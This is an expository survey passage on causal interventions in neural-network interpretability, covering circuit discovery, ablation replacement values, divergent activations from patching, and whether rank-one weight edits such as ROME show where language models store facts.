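GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, not counting connections to and from MLPs. Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the choice of edges. Their algorithm works back from the output towards the input and, at each component, tries replacing the signal on one incoming edge at a time with the signal from a corrupted run. If the network's predictions change by less than a chosen threshold, the edge stays corrupted for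 the rest of the search. Otherwise, its signal returns to normal. The corrupted edges carry fixed, saved values, while the remaining edges carry whatever their senders now compute.

The order in which the algorithm tests edges can change which ones it keeps, because each decision depends on earlier ones. In the toy network where Y is the larger of M and B, let the clean input be 1 and the corrupted input 0. If the algorithm tests the edge from M first, the output stays at 1, so the algorithm removes that edge. It then has to keep the edge from B, because corrupting both would give 0. If it tests the edge from B first, it keeps only the edge from M. Either edge is sufficient by itself, but neither result shows that the network has two sufficient sets of connections.

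*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability research, describes a faster method by Syed and colleagues called edge attribution patching. For each edge, the method multiplies the change in the sender's output by the gradient, the rate at which the score responds to a small change in the receiver's input. Two forward passes and one backward pass cover all the edges, without a separate experiment for each. No edit takes place, so the result is a linear prediction of what an edit would do. If the score is the square of the receiver's input and the edit would lower that input from 3 to 2, the predicted fall in the score is 6, while the actual fall is 5. The survey also describes a refinement by Hanna and colleagues that integrates gradients to make the resulting circuits more faithful.

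Vaidyanathan and colleagues count path patching and edge attribution patching among the field's standard tools, but their objection to scoring components one at a time also applies to edges. They cite a 2024 study by Shi and colleagues in which knocking out all of a model's edges did less damage than knocking out only those in the indirect-object circuit. They found the same pattern when they ablated heads.

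### Causal scrubbing

Path patching tests a claim about where information flows. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, also tests a claim about what the information is. Like path patching, it rewrites the network as a tree, but its hypotheses specify which inputs are equivalent for a component. Suppose the hypothesis is that some component records only whether a number is even. When the input is 4, the test may replace that component's activation with one from a run on 10. It does the same for the components further back in the tree, and it draws random inputs for every branch that is irrelevant under the hypothesis. The test holds fixed only the features that matter under the hypothesis, so if the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before.

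Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe path patching as a special case of causal scrubbing in which the hypothesis includes no claim about which inputs are equivalent. Path patching needs only two inputs per test, whereas causal scrubbing generally needs more. They also warn against judging either kind of test by the average loss, since increases on some inputs can cancel decreases on others.

### Edges in a residual stream

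A transformer has no separate channel from one head to another, because each component reads the whole residual stream. To edit a single connection, a researcher replaces the sender's original output, s, with its output on the other input, s′, only in what the receiver reads. If the stream is z, the receiver gets z − s + s′ and everything else gets z.

On this definition, every component has an edge to every later component at the same position, whether or not the later one responds to it. There are far more paths than edges, because each layer that adds to the stream doubles the number of paths. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers and 12 MLPs, which makes 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, paths at a single position, without counting attention heads separately.

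Which edges a researcher can edit also depends on how they write the sum. They can treat an attention layer as one component or as several heads, or split an activation into its part along some direction and the remainder. Each version computes the same function but has different edges. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider a layer that erases its input, so that f₀(x) = −x and the stream x + f₀(x) is always 0. Changing x from 1 to 0 along the direct edge alone moves the stream to −1. Changing it along the edge through f₀ alone moves the stream to 1. Changing it along both leaves the stream at 0, because the two effects cancel. Patrawala and colleagues found that layers often reverse part of what the previous layer added, so trained models may contain many partial versions of this cancellation.

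Normalisation connects the edges in another way. The network divides the stream by its length before each component reads it, as it does before computing the logits. (It may also subtract an average and rescale the entries, but that doesn't matter here.) Suppose two senders, S and T, contribute (3, 0) and (0, 4). The stream is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the receiver gets (0.6, 0.8). Replacing S's contribution with zero leaves (0, 4), which has length 4, so the receiver gets (0, 1). Editing the edge from S has therefore raised the second number, which came entirely from T, from 0.8 to 1.

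This is still a do-operation on the signal from S if the normalisation counts as part of the receiver's mechanism. But the effects of the edges are no longer additive. If the receiver outputs the sum of its two numbers, it starts at 1.4. Removing either signal alone lowers the output by 0.4, while removing both lowers it by 1.4. A researcher can avoid this by holding the divisor at 5. Removing S then lowers the output by 0.6 and removing T lowers it by 0.8, for a total of 1.4. However, holding the divisor fixed is a second intervention, and it excludes one of the ways S affects the receiver. *Interpretability in the Wild* recomputed the normalisation in its path patching, so its edge effects include changes in how the receiver scales every other signal.

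## What follows when an edit inserts a value the network never produces?

A do-operation can set a variable to any value, including one it would never take by itself. In the toy network, M is always 0 or 1, but do(M = 5) is still valid. If Y is the larger of M and B, the output is 5, which is the correct result for M = 5. But this result is limited as evidence about ordinary runs, because M is never 5 in them.

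Inserting a value the network never produces can show that a pathway is able to produce a behaviour, but it takes further evidence to show that the behaviour relies on that pathway in ordinary runs. In slides for a talk, Grant, Han and colleagues likewise distinguish finding *a* computational pathway that does something from finding *the* pathway that does it. Ablations raise the same problem. A network may fail after an ablation because the replacement value disrupts the behaviour, even if the behaviour doesn't normally depend on the information the component carries.

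### Natural values in unnatural combinations

Patching in an activation from another run inserts a value that the component produces on some input. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), cites several studies that prefer patching to adding noise or inserting constants for this reason. But the patched value can still conflict with the rest of the network. In the toy network, noising or denoising M makes it differ from B, even though the two agree on every input, and a component's interaction with its bypass shows up when they differ.

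Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that swapping coordinates between activation vectors a layer naturally produces can give a vector outside that natural set, unless the set already contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. The toy network's set contains only two of the four combinations, (0, 0) and (1, 1). If natural activations instead fill a disc of radius 5 around the origin, taking the first coordinate from (5, 0) and the second from (0, 5) gives (5, 5), which is outside the disc, about 7.07 from the centre. Among convex sets, which contain the straight line between any two of their points, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes contain every combination.

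In a real layer, the components probably can't take every combination of their individual values. Li and Janson (2024) point out in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that a neuron's value can usually be predicted almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so nearly any edit to a single component creates a combination that ordinary runs never would. If we rejected every edit that left the natural distribution, hardly any would remain. It is more useful to ask how the unnatural state affects later computation.

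### Choosing the replacement value

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that an ablation's result depends on the replacement value, which researchers often leave implicit.

A small example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose a component's activation h(x) is 1 on half of the inputs and 3 on the other half, and the network outputs h(x)², which is 1 or 9. The loss is the average squared difference between the ablated and original outputs. In the table, x′ is another input, and the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

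| Ablation | Replacement for h(x) | What it removes | What it adds | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Everything h says about x | A value that may be far from any natural one | 41 |
| Mean | The average of h(x′) over all inputs | Everything h says about x | A blend that may match no input | 17 |
| Resampling | h(x′) for a randomly drawn x′ | Everything h says about x | Specific information about x′ | 32 |
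| Noise | h(x) + noise | Part of what h says about x | Random variation | 21 |
| Counterfactual | h(x′) for a partner x′ chosen to match x | What differs between x and its partner | The partner's version of it | Depends on the partner |
| Optimal | The constant with the lowest average loss | Everything h says about x | As little misleading information as a constant allows | 16 |

The best constant here is √5, or about 2.24, which makes the output 5 on every input. Resampling has twice the loss, even though it inserts only values the network naturally produces, because a natural value can still carry wrong information about the input. When resampling inserts a 3, the rest of the network computes the output for an input in the second half, but half the time the actual input is in the first.

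Li and Janson call the loss of information about x "deletion", and the harm done by the inserted value "spoofing". Spoofing can make the network treat x like some other input, or put it in a state unlike any that occurred in training. Researchers usually run ablation studies to measure deletion. In the example, no constant can bring the loss below 16, because the network no longer has information about which half the input came from. Resampling adds another 16 through spoofing.

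Training the network with dropout, which sets random components to zero, could also make zero a neutral value that the network learns to treat as "no information". But as Li and Janson point out, this produces a different network from the one under study, and it encourages the network to spread functions across many components, which makes behaviours harder to localise.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson propose measuring a component's importance by the best performance the model could have achieved without it. They keep the rest of the model fixed and replace the component's activation with a constant a*, which is the same for every input. They choose a* to minimise the average loss between the ablated and the original predictions, using gradient descent starting from the mean activation.

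No input-independent replacement can have a lower average loss than a*, the constant with the lowest average loss. A random replacement that ignores the input draws a constant from some distribution, so its expected loss is an average of those constants' losses, none of which is lower than that of a*. This proof doesn't cover noise or counterfactual ablation, because both leave some information about the input x in the replacement.

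Li and Janson compared the methods on every attention head and MLP in GPT-2 small, using the indirect-object task. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. By their definition, most of the loss that the older methods measured was due to spoofing. Optimal ablation also came closest to ranking the components as counterfactual ablation did, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation and about 0.83 for both mean ablation and resampling.

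Li and Janson found similar differences for whole circuits. With 1,000 edges kept and all others ablated, the best circuit's loss under optimal ablation was 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. Under the other ablation methods, automatic searches found circuits with fewer edges and 84–85% lower loss than the circuit researchers had worked out by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size as the manual one had only 29% lower loss. Li and Janson take this as a sign that spoofing had made the manual circuit look worse than it was.

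The replacement value also affects where researchers locate a behaviour. In causal tracing, researchers corrupt the subject of a factual prompt and check which components restore the answer when given their activations from the uncorrupted prompt. When Li and Janson corrupted the subject with noise in GPT-2 XL, the best group of five neighbouring attention layers recovered 20.2% of the lost probability at the last token. When they used an optimised constant instead, the best group recovered 42.6%, but the average for groups centred on layers 15 to 23 fell from 7.0% to 1.7%.

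If optimal ablation of a single component seriously damages performance on a task even with the best constant, the network's normal performance does depend on how that component varies between inputs. Gradient descent may miss the best constant, so the measured damage could be somewhat too high. A low loss for a circuit is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the remaining parts can do the task when helpful constants replace everything else. The network may never have done the task that way. Li and Janson acknowledge that their method could elicit mechanisms the model didn't previously use, but think this unlikely for complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste capacity. The self-repair that McGrath and colleagues observed gives some reason to doubt this, since it suggests that trained models do contain redundant mechanisms.

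Later tests gave mixed results. Mueller and colleagues used edge attribution patching to find circuits under three kinds of ablation, and scored how closely circuits of many sizes tracked the full model, where 0 is perfect. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, counterfactual ablation scored 0.03, mean ablation 0.29 and optimal ablation 0.30. In the small model Qwen-2.5 0.5B, the scores were much closer, at 0.15, 0.18 and 0.16. Mueller and colleagues had expected counterfactual ablation to score best, because they also used it to evaluate the circuits. They also computed the optimal constants separately from the search for the circuit, whereas Li and Janson optimise the two together. One part of the benchmark uses a model with a known circuit, so the results can be scored without ablation. There, counterfactual ablation was slightly worse at identifying the right edges, scoring 0.73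 against 0.78 for mean ablation and 0.77 for optimal ablation, where 1 is perfect.

### Harmless divergence

Grant and colleagues call an edited activation divergent if it lies outside the set of activations that the network naturally produces for the class the edit is meant to imitate. They tested three common methods of editing activations in language models: adding the difference between two average activations, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a change of basis in which some coordinates act like a high-level variable when patched. They measured divergence with the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points of one set must move to turn it into another. For all three methods, the edited activations were further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other.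 Grant and colleagues stress that this doesn't invalidate the methods or their conclusions.

An edit can insert a value the network never produces without affecting later computation. Suppose the next layer receives h = (h₁, h₂) and computes only h₁ − h₂ and 2h₁ − 2h₂. Adding (1, 1) to h changes neither, so the layer computes the same outputs for (3, 1) and (4, 2), even if the network never produces (4, 2). Directions like (1, 1) form the null space of the layer's weights.

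Divergence can also be harmless when the network does use the edited coordinate. Suppose later layers depend only on the sign of a coordinate b, and b tends to be larger when another coordinate a is larger. Natural activations might include (a, b) = (1, 1) and (4, 3). Patching b from the first into the second gives the new combination (4, 1), but b is still positive, so the network behaves as before. This edit is acceptable evidence that b's sign matters.

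Whether it is harmless to insert a value the network never produces depends on the claim. The edit may be fine for a claim about a block's overall output but misleading for a claim about how the block computes that output.

### A hidden pathway that gives the expected answer

Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which an edit succeeds for the wrong reason. Its activation has four entries, and three units read them:

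u₁ = 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5

u₂ = h₂ − 0.5

u₃ = h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

Each unit outputs 0 if its result is negative. The score is the sum of the three outputs, and a positive score means class A. Natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B.

To turn B into A, the experimenter adds the average of A minus the average of B, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

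| Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: either activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B (0, 0, 1, 0), edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B (0, 0, 1, 1), edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of the two A activations: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both edits produce class A, as intended. But on (0, 0, 1, 0) the edit works only through u₃, which is inactive on every natural input. Removing u₃ would not change the output on any natural input. The experiment shows that u₃ can produce an A, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network normally recognises A this way.

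Grant and colleagues suggest moving the edited activation to the nearest point in the convex hull of natural A activations, the set of all their weighted averages. The edit then no longer produces an A, which they take as confirmation that its success came from divergence. The last row of the table shows a problem with this check. The nearest point is the average of the two A activations, which the network doesn't classify as A. The other edited activation moves to the same point, so it also fails the check, even though it had worked through u₁, a unit that natural A inputs use. A weighted average of natural activations can itself be unnatural, so mean ablation also calls for caution.

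An edit can also cause a change that stays dormant until the context changes. Grant and colleagues add a class C and a number v that represents the context. Class A then scores u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃, class B always scores 0.25, and class C scores u₃ + v − 1. The highest score wins, and ties go to the earlier letter. With v = 0, the edited activation (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) gives A and B scores of 0.25 and C a score of −0.5, so A wins the tie. With v = 1, C scores 0.5 and wins. On natural inputs, C wins only when v is above 1.25. An experimenter who tested only v = 0 would conclude that the edit changes the answer from B to A and does nothing else. Ruling out such dormant changes would require testing every context.

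### Training an edit to stay close to natural activations

DAS normally chooses its coordinates by how often patching them gives the expected output, so nothing in its training discourages a hidden pathway that also gives that output. Grant and colleagues add a penalty for divergence, the counterfactual latent loss. For each edit, they collect natural activations with the high-level values that the edit is supposed to produce, and average them to get a target t. For an edited activation ĥ, the penalty is

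½ × (distance from ĥ to t)² − ½ × (cosine of the angle between ĥ and t)

They multiply this by a weight and add it to the usual training loss. Training adjusts only the change of basis that defines the edit, so the network under study stays the same.

In a language model based on Llama, adding the penalty with a small weight reduced the earth mover's distance, and the edits gave the expected output as often as before. Grant and colleagues also trained a small classifier on artificial data with ten classes, applying the penalty only to the coordinates that DAS had identified as causal. Training on outputs alone gave a distance of 0.032 and an accuracy of 99.7%, while training on the penalty alone gave a distance of 0.007 and an accuracy of 99.9%.

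The penalty also helped when they learned the coordinates on one group of classes and tested them on another. Over 30 training runs, accuracy on the new classes tended to be lower when the distance was greater, and distance accounted for about 73% of the variation in accuracy. The runs used three different combinations of losses, so the correlation may partly reflect other differences between them. Grant and colleagues say that reducing divergence lowers the risk of hidden pathways without eliminating it, and that their penalty doesn't single out harmful divergence. The penalty's target is also an average, so it could have the same problem as the average of the two A activations above.

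### Checking an edited run

Grant and colleagues ask researchers to report how far their edits move activations and to test the edits in different contexts. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) does both. When its edits exceed a set strength, it interprets only the order of the effects, not their size.

Measures of distance can be hard to interpret. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its edited activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals. But at the same positions, 95% of pairs of natural activations had a similarity of at least 0.997, so a score above 0.99 is weak evidence that the edits stayed in the natural range. The paper's control is more convincing because edits at the next token position moved activations about as far but had a very different effect on the model's stated confidence. That makes general disruption an unlikely explanation,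 though a hidden pathway specific to the original position could still produce the effect.

Controls are just as important for ablations. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) requires the effect of ablating a head to exceed that of ablating matched heads, on data not used to choose the head. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ablated circuits of attention heads and MLPs in five language models. For most tasks, ablating the task's circuit did more damage than ablating a random set of the same size and mix of components. But ablating another task's circuit did nearly as much damage, with a difference of 0.7 percentage points of accuracy for one method of finding circuits and 5.4 for another. Random controls alone would have made these circuits look specific to their tasks. Li and Subramani used zero ablation, and their conclusions also held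 with mean ablation.

Repeating an experiment with other replacement values tests whether the result depends on one unusual choice. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) used four kinds of corrupted input to find circuits in a protein language model, and the kind of corruption affected the size of the circuits more than the mechanism they revealed. Agreement across replacements is reassuring, but all of them could still create combinations of activations that the network never produces.

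*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tests the checks by planting hidden pathways in pretrained language models. Switching off a planted pathway shows exactly which edits depended on it. On a task about gender, two common measures of distance from natural activations did worse than chance at identifying those edits in every model, because successful edits that used the planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than the others. On other tasks, the measures were at best weakly informative. Staying close to natural activations is therefore poor evidence that an edit used the normal pathway.

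The paper proposes restricting later units to the values they take in natural runs with the same output, then measuring how much of the edited result survives. In the network with three units, this would hold u₃ at 0, and the edit that relied on u₃ would fail. The method is unreliable when a hidden pathway uses units within their normal range, because the restriction then changes nothing. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, successful edits almost never relied on units outside their normal range. This suggests that hidden pathways using such units may be rare in practice, but those that stay within the normal range could still be common.

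## What does changing the weights show about the place that was changed?

Changing a weight affects every activation the network computes with it, at every position and on every input, whereas overwriting an activation affects one run, at the token positions the researcher chooses.

### Two readings of a weight edit

Suppose a component computes h = wx, and a researcher changes the weight w from 2 to 3. If the causal model's variables are activations, the edit is a soft intervention that replaces the mechanism "double x" with "triple x". The network uses the same w at every token position, so on a ten-token prompt the edit changes the mechanisms of ten activations at once. If w is itself a variable, as in the causal model that Ravfogel and colleagues use, the edit is do(w = 3), which leaves every other weight unchanged.

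On either reading, the edit supports the claim that changing this weight changed the output, but it doesn't show which of the ten activations mattered or that the old weight stored what the edit replaced. Researchers have tested the last inference, about where information is stored, most thoroughly on facts.

### A rank-one edit

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat the last weight matrix of an MLP as a memory that maps keys to values. A key is the vector of neuron activations at some token, such as the last token of "Space Needle". The value is what the MLP then adds to the residual stream. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes the matrix W so that a chosen key k* produces a new value v*, while disturbing the outputs for other keys as little as possible:

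new W = W + (v* − Wk*)uᵀ, where u = C⁻¹k* / (k* · C⁻¹k*)

The matrix C records which keys are common in a large sample of text. For any key k, the edit changes the output by (u · k) times the vector v* − Wk*. Since u · k* = 1, the output for the chosen key k* changes by the full vector, while outputs for other keys change in proportion to their overlap with u.

For example, let W double a key's first entry and leave the second unchanged. The edit should make the key (1, 0) produce (0, 3) instead of (2, 0), a change of (−2, 3). If the sampled keys point evenly in all directions, u is (1, 0). If the sample contains only (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), in equal numbers, u is (1, −0.75).

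| Key | Original output | Edited, u = (1, 0) | Edited, u = (1, −0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (1.2, 0.8) | (0, 2.6) | (1.2, 0.8) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1.5, −1.25) |

With u = (1, 0), the key (0.6, 0.8) gets 60% of the change because it resembles the chosen key. With u = (1, −0.75), the output for (0.6, 0.8) stays the same, but the output for (0, 1) changes instead. A real MLP has thousands of neurons but handles far more keys, so no choice of u can leave the outputs for all the other keys unchanged.

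Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, derive the same relation for the matrix that combines the outputs of attention heads. A rank-one change to this matrix acts like steering, because it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, but the strength of the steering varies with the current activation.

### Tracing facts and editing them

To choose a layer, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of denoising. They ran GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", corrupted the subject's tokens with random noise, and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" came back when they restored different activations.

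Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. When Meng and colleagues froze the MLPs at that token in their corrupted state, restoring the lowest layers no longer helped. They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about the subject at its last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

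They tested this account with ROME, using it to edit false facts into the model, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. On CounterFact, a dataset they built for these tests, the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the correct one on 100% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects, it still gave the correct answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer did as well on the edited prompts but scored only 40.4% on similar subjects. After the ROME edit, the model wrote that Curie had collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister, but it still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy.

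Meng and colleagues also tried edits at other layers and token positions. Edits worked best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, near where the tracing effects had peaked. They took this as confirmation that the model stores facts there.

### Does tracing predict where edits work?

That comparison averages over facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether it holds for individual facts. For each of 652 CounterFact facts that the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J completes correctly, they measured the tracing effect of the MLPs around a given layer, then used ROME to edit the same layer. Their rewrite score is the rise in the false answer's probability as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

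Facts with larger tracing effects at layer 6 were not easier to rewrite there, as they should have been if the best place to edit a fact is where the model stores it. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6 and near zero in most layers. Many facts had their largest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit in this model. Across all edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score. Tracing effects alone explained 1.6%, and adding them to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8%.

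One weakness of these figures is that the average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with scores for paraphrases and for similar subjects, with GPT-2 XL, and with a second dataset. They also tried MEMIT, which spreads the change over several layers, and two versions of fine-tuning. Across all the methods and editing goals they tried, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. Much of the variance was therefore still unexplained, but tracing effects added at most 3.2 percentage points.

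Hase and colleagues chose some of those goals to try to recover a connection between tracing and editing. They tried erasing a fact, strengthening it, and a task they call fact forcing, in which the edit must make the model give the right answer despite noise added to the subject. Fact forcing has the same input and aim as causal tracing. It showed the clearest positive relationship when they edited by fine-tuning, but tracing results still explained only a further 3% of the variance. Always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer from the tracing results.

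### Why both results can be true

Tracing can correctly identify a component's role even when editing a different component works just as well. For example, suppose the score is the logit of "Seattle" minus the logit of "Paris", and two MLPs, A and B, add to it.

| Run | A adds | B adds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Corrupted prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted prompt, A restored | 5 | 0 | 5 |
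| Corrupted prompt, B restored | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean prompt, A's weights edited | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| Clean prompt, B's weights edited | 5 | −10 | −5 |

Tracing correctly finds that only component A carries the answer, but editing either A or B makes the model output "Paris". Tracing can insert only a value that B already produces, and B produces the same value on both prompts, so inserting it changes nothing. With a weight edit, the researcher gives B a new value chosen to produce "Paris". The edit's success depends on whether B's input identifies the subject and whether later layers pass on what B adds. Both conditions depend heavily on B's position in the network, which may be why the choice of layer predicted editing success much better than tracing did.

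Hase and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that an edit to one layer can override information the model has built up in others. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this surprising because later layers need the right information from earlier ones. But Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit to one of them can't show that the original fact was stored there.

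Tracing results are also specific to a particular prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's link with Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the sentence was worded. A weight edit changes the edited layer's function for all three sentences, so there may be no single traced layer for the edit to match.

Layers that matter in tracing can still be good places to edit on average. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared ordinary language models with diffusion models, which start from a row of masked tokens and fill them in over several steps. In both kinds, tracing pointed to early-to-middle MLPs at the subject's last token. The best layers for editing the diffusion models overlapped with the traced layers but didn't match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose their layers by trying them. In models that take speech as input,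 *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that layers and word positions with larger tracing effects also gave better edits. Both findings are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, because they come from comparing different places in the network, whereas Hase and colleagues compared different facts at the same place.

A failed edit is also only weak evidence that the location was wrong. Park and Jo's edits worked in diffusion models when the new answer was one token long, but did much worse with longer answers. They had fitted each edit with the answer fully masked, but the model fills in a long answer over several steps, so it also has to work from partly filled answers. Including partly filled answers in the fitting recovered much of the lost performance at the same location.

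### Edits at random locations

An edit may be better evidence about the chosen location if it works much better there than elsewhere. Wang and Veitch tested this with truthfulness. An earlier method trained a classifier on each attention head's activations to distinguish true from false answers, then added a steering vector to each of the 16 heads, out of 1,024, with the most accurate classifiers. Wang and Veitch repeated this in Alpaca-7B and found that steering the chosen heads improved answers much more than steering 16 random ones.

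They then replaced the steering vectors with the best edits they could find, which were rank-one weight changes trained to favour truthful answers and limited to selected heads. At the 16 chosen heads, these edits worked about as well as training the output matrices of every attention layer. Edits at random heads often worked just as well. When they sampled 24 heads and edited them one at a time, five of the single-head edits matched the full training. None of those five heads was among those whose activations best distinguished true from false answers.

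The apparent advantage of the chosen heads came largely from the editing method, which computed its vectors from the same activations it used to choose the heads. A random-location control is therefore informative only if the edit is equally well suited to the chosen and random locations. The chosen heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, so they may still have a special role in how the model ranks given answers.

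### Aiming at an intermediate step

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) reply to Hase and colleagues that the method used to locate a fact matters. Causal tracing ranks components by their effect on the output, so it may favour those that turn a fact into an answer over those that retrieve it. To find the components that retrieve an athlete's sport, Guo and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the sport from each layer's activations, and chose the MLPs in the layers where accuracy rose quickly. For other facts, they used path patching to find MLPs that acted through the components that produce the answer.

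They then fine-tuned only the chosen components of three models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, to make the models name the wrong sport for athletes. Edits based on causal tracing often did no better than updating the whole model, as Hase and colleagues would expect. Edits to the retrieval step carried over better to multiple-choice questions, producing the new answer over 40% more often than edits to any other location.

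Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. Knowing one athlete's sport doesn't help predict another's, so improvement on the other half suggests that the edit had hidden the old facts without removing them. The models recovered up to 63% of these held-out facts after edits based on causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the retrieval step.

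This is better evidence about location than a changed answer, because it compares locations by what remains after the edit. It doesn't overturn the earlier result, which concerned a different localisation method and mostly a different measure of success. The advantage also varied by task. When Guo and colleagues took all the athletes in one sport and changed their sport at once, most locations did about equally well. The retraining test was informative for only one of their tasks.

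### Do edited facts behave like learned ones?

If an edit replaces the stored fact, everything that depends on the fact should change with it. High scores on paraphrases are only limited evidence of this. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reports that edited models tend to give the same answer whether they are asked what something is or what it is not. Even an edit stating that X is *not* Y can make the model answer "Y". Such an edit has associated the subject with a word without capturing the statement's meaning.

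Questions that chain two facts are harder. To name the river in the Space Needle's city, a model must first find the city and then use it to find the river. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied ROME at different depths and found that edits to later layers can come too late for the second step. These edits also generalised much worse, and edited models sometimes gave the new fact as the answer when the question asked for something else. Replacing the single edit with redundant ones raised accuracy on two-step questions by at least 15.5 percentage points, roughly doubling it, but made the models somewhat less fluent and less accurate on unrelated facts. The choice of layer matters here because the edited fact must be available in time for later layers to use it, so its effect is again weak evidence about where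 the original fact was stored.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested more distant consequences of implanting false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. One of their 24 false facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. AlphaEdit, a newer method related to ROME, generally failed to make the model use the false facts in such tasks. Fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents about a world in which the fact was true, mixed with ordinary web text, often succeeded. Slocum and colleagues had to break detailed stories into single-sentence edits for AlphaEdit, which may have disadvantaged it.

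In the example with two MLPs, editing B leaves A's contribution to "Seattle" intact, so undoing the edit to B would restore the old answer. Something similar seems to happen in practice. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) trained a single mask that switches off some of the edited weights (less than 10% of them, according to *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026)). The mask recovered the original facts for over 80% of the edits used to train it and for 70% of other edits. A mask can't supply facts it was never trained on, so those facts must have survived in the edited model. Fine-tuning can leave old facts behind too. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes models that give the new answer after fine-tuning but accept both the old and the new one when asked to check them.

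*Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that when models are fine-tuned, they lose edited facts more easily than those they learned in pretraining. The paper proposes that an edit concentrates a fact in the layer it changes, while pretraining spreads facts over many layers. If that is right, the edit itself creates the localised storage that its success seemed to reveal. How many edits survive also depends on the editing method. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025), fine-tuning removed more of AlphaEdit's edits than MEMIT's. In one case, fine-tuning on unrelated data raised the success rate of 1,000 MEMIT edits by 3.37 percentage points, because some edits that had failed began to work.

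### Removing a component and training without it

Ablating a component in a trained network is a different intervention from training a network that never had it. Training computes the weights from the data, the architecture and a random starting point, so a causal model that includes training has arrows from these three to the weights, and from the weights to the activations. Ablation acts on the trained network and leaves the other weights unchanged. Training without the component changes the architecture, so all the other weights can change too.

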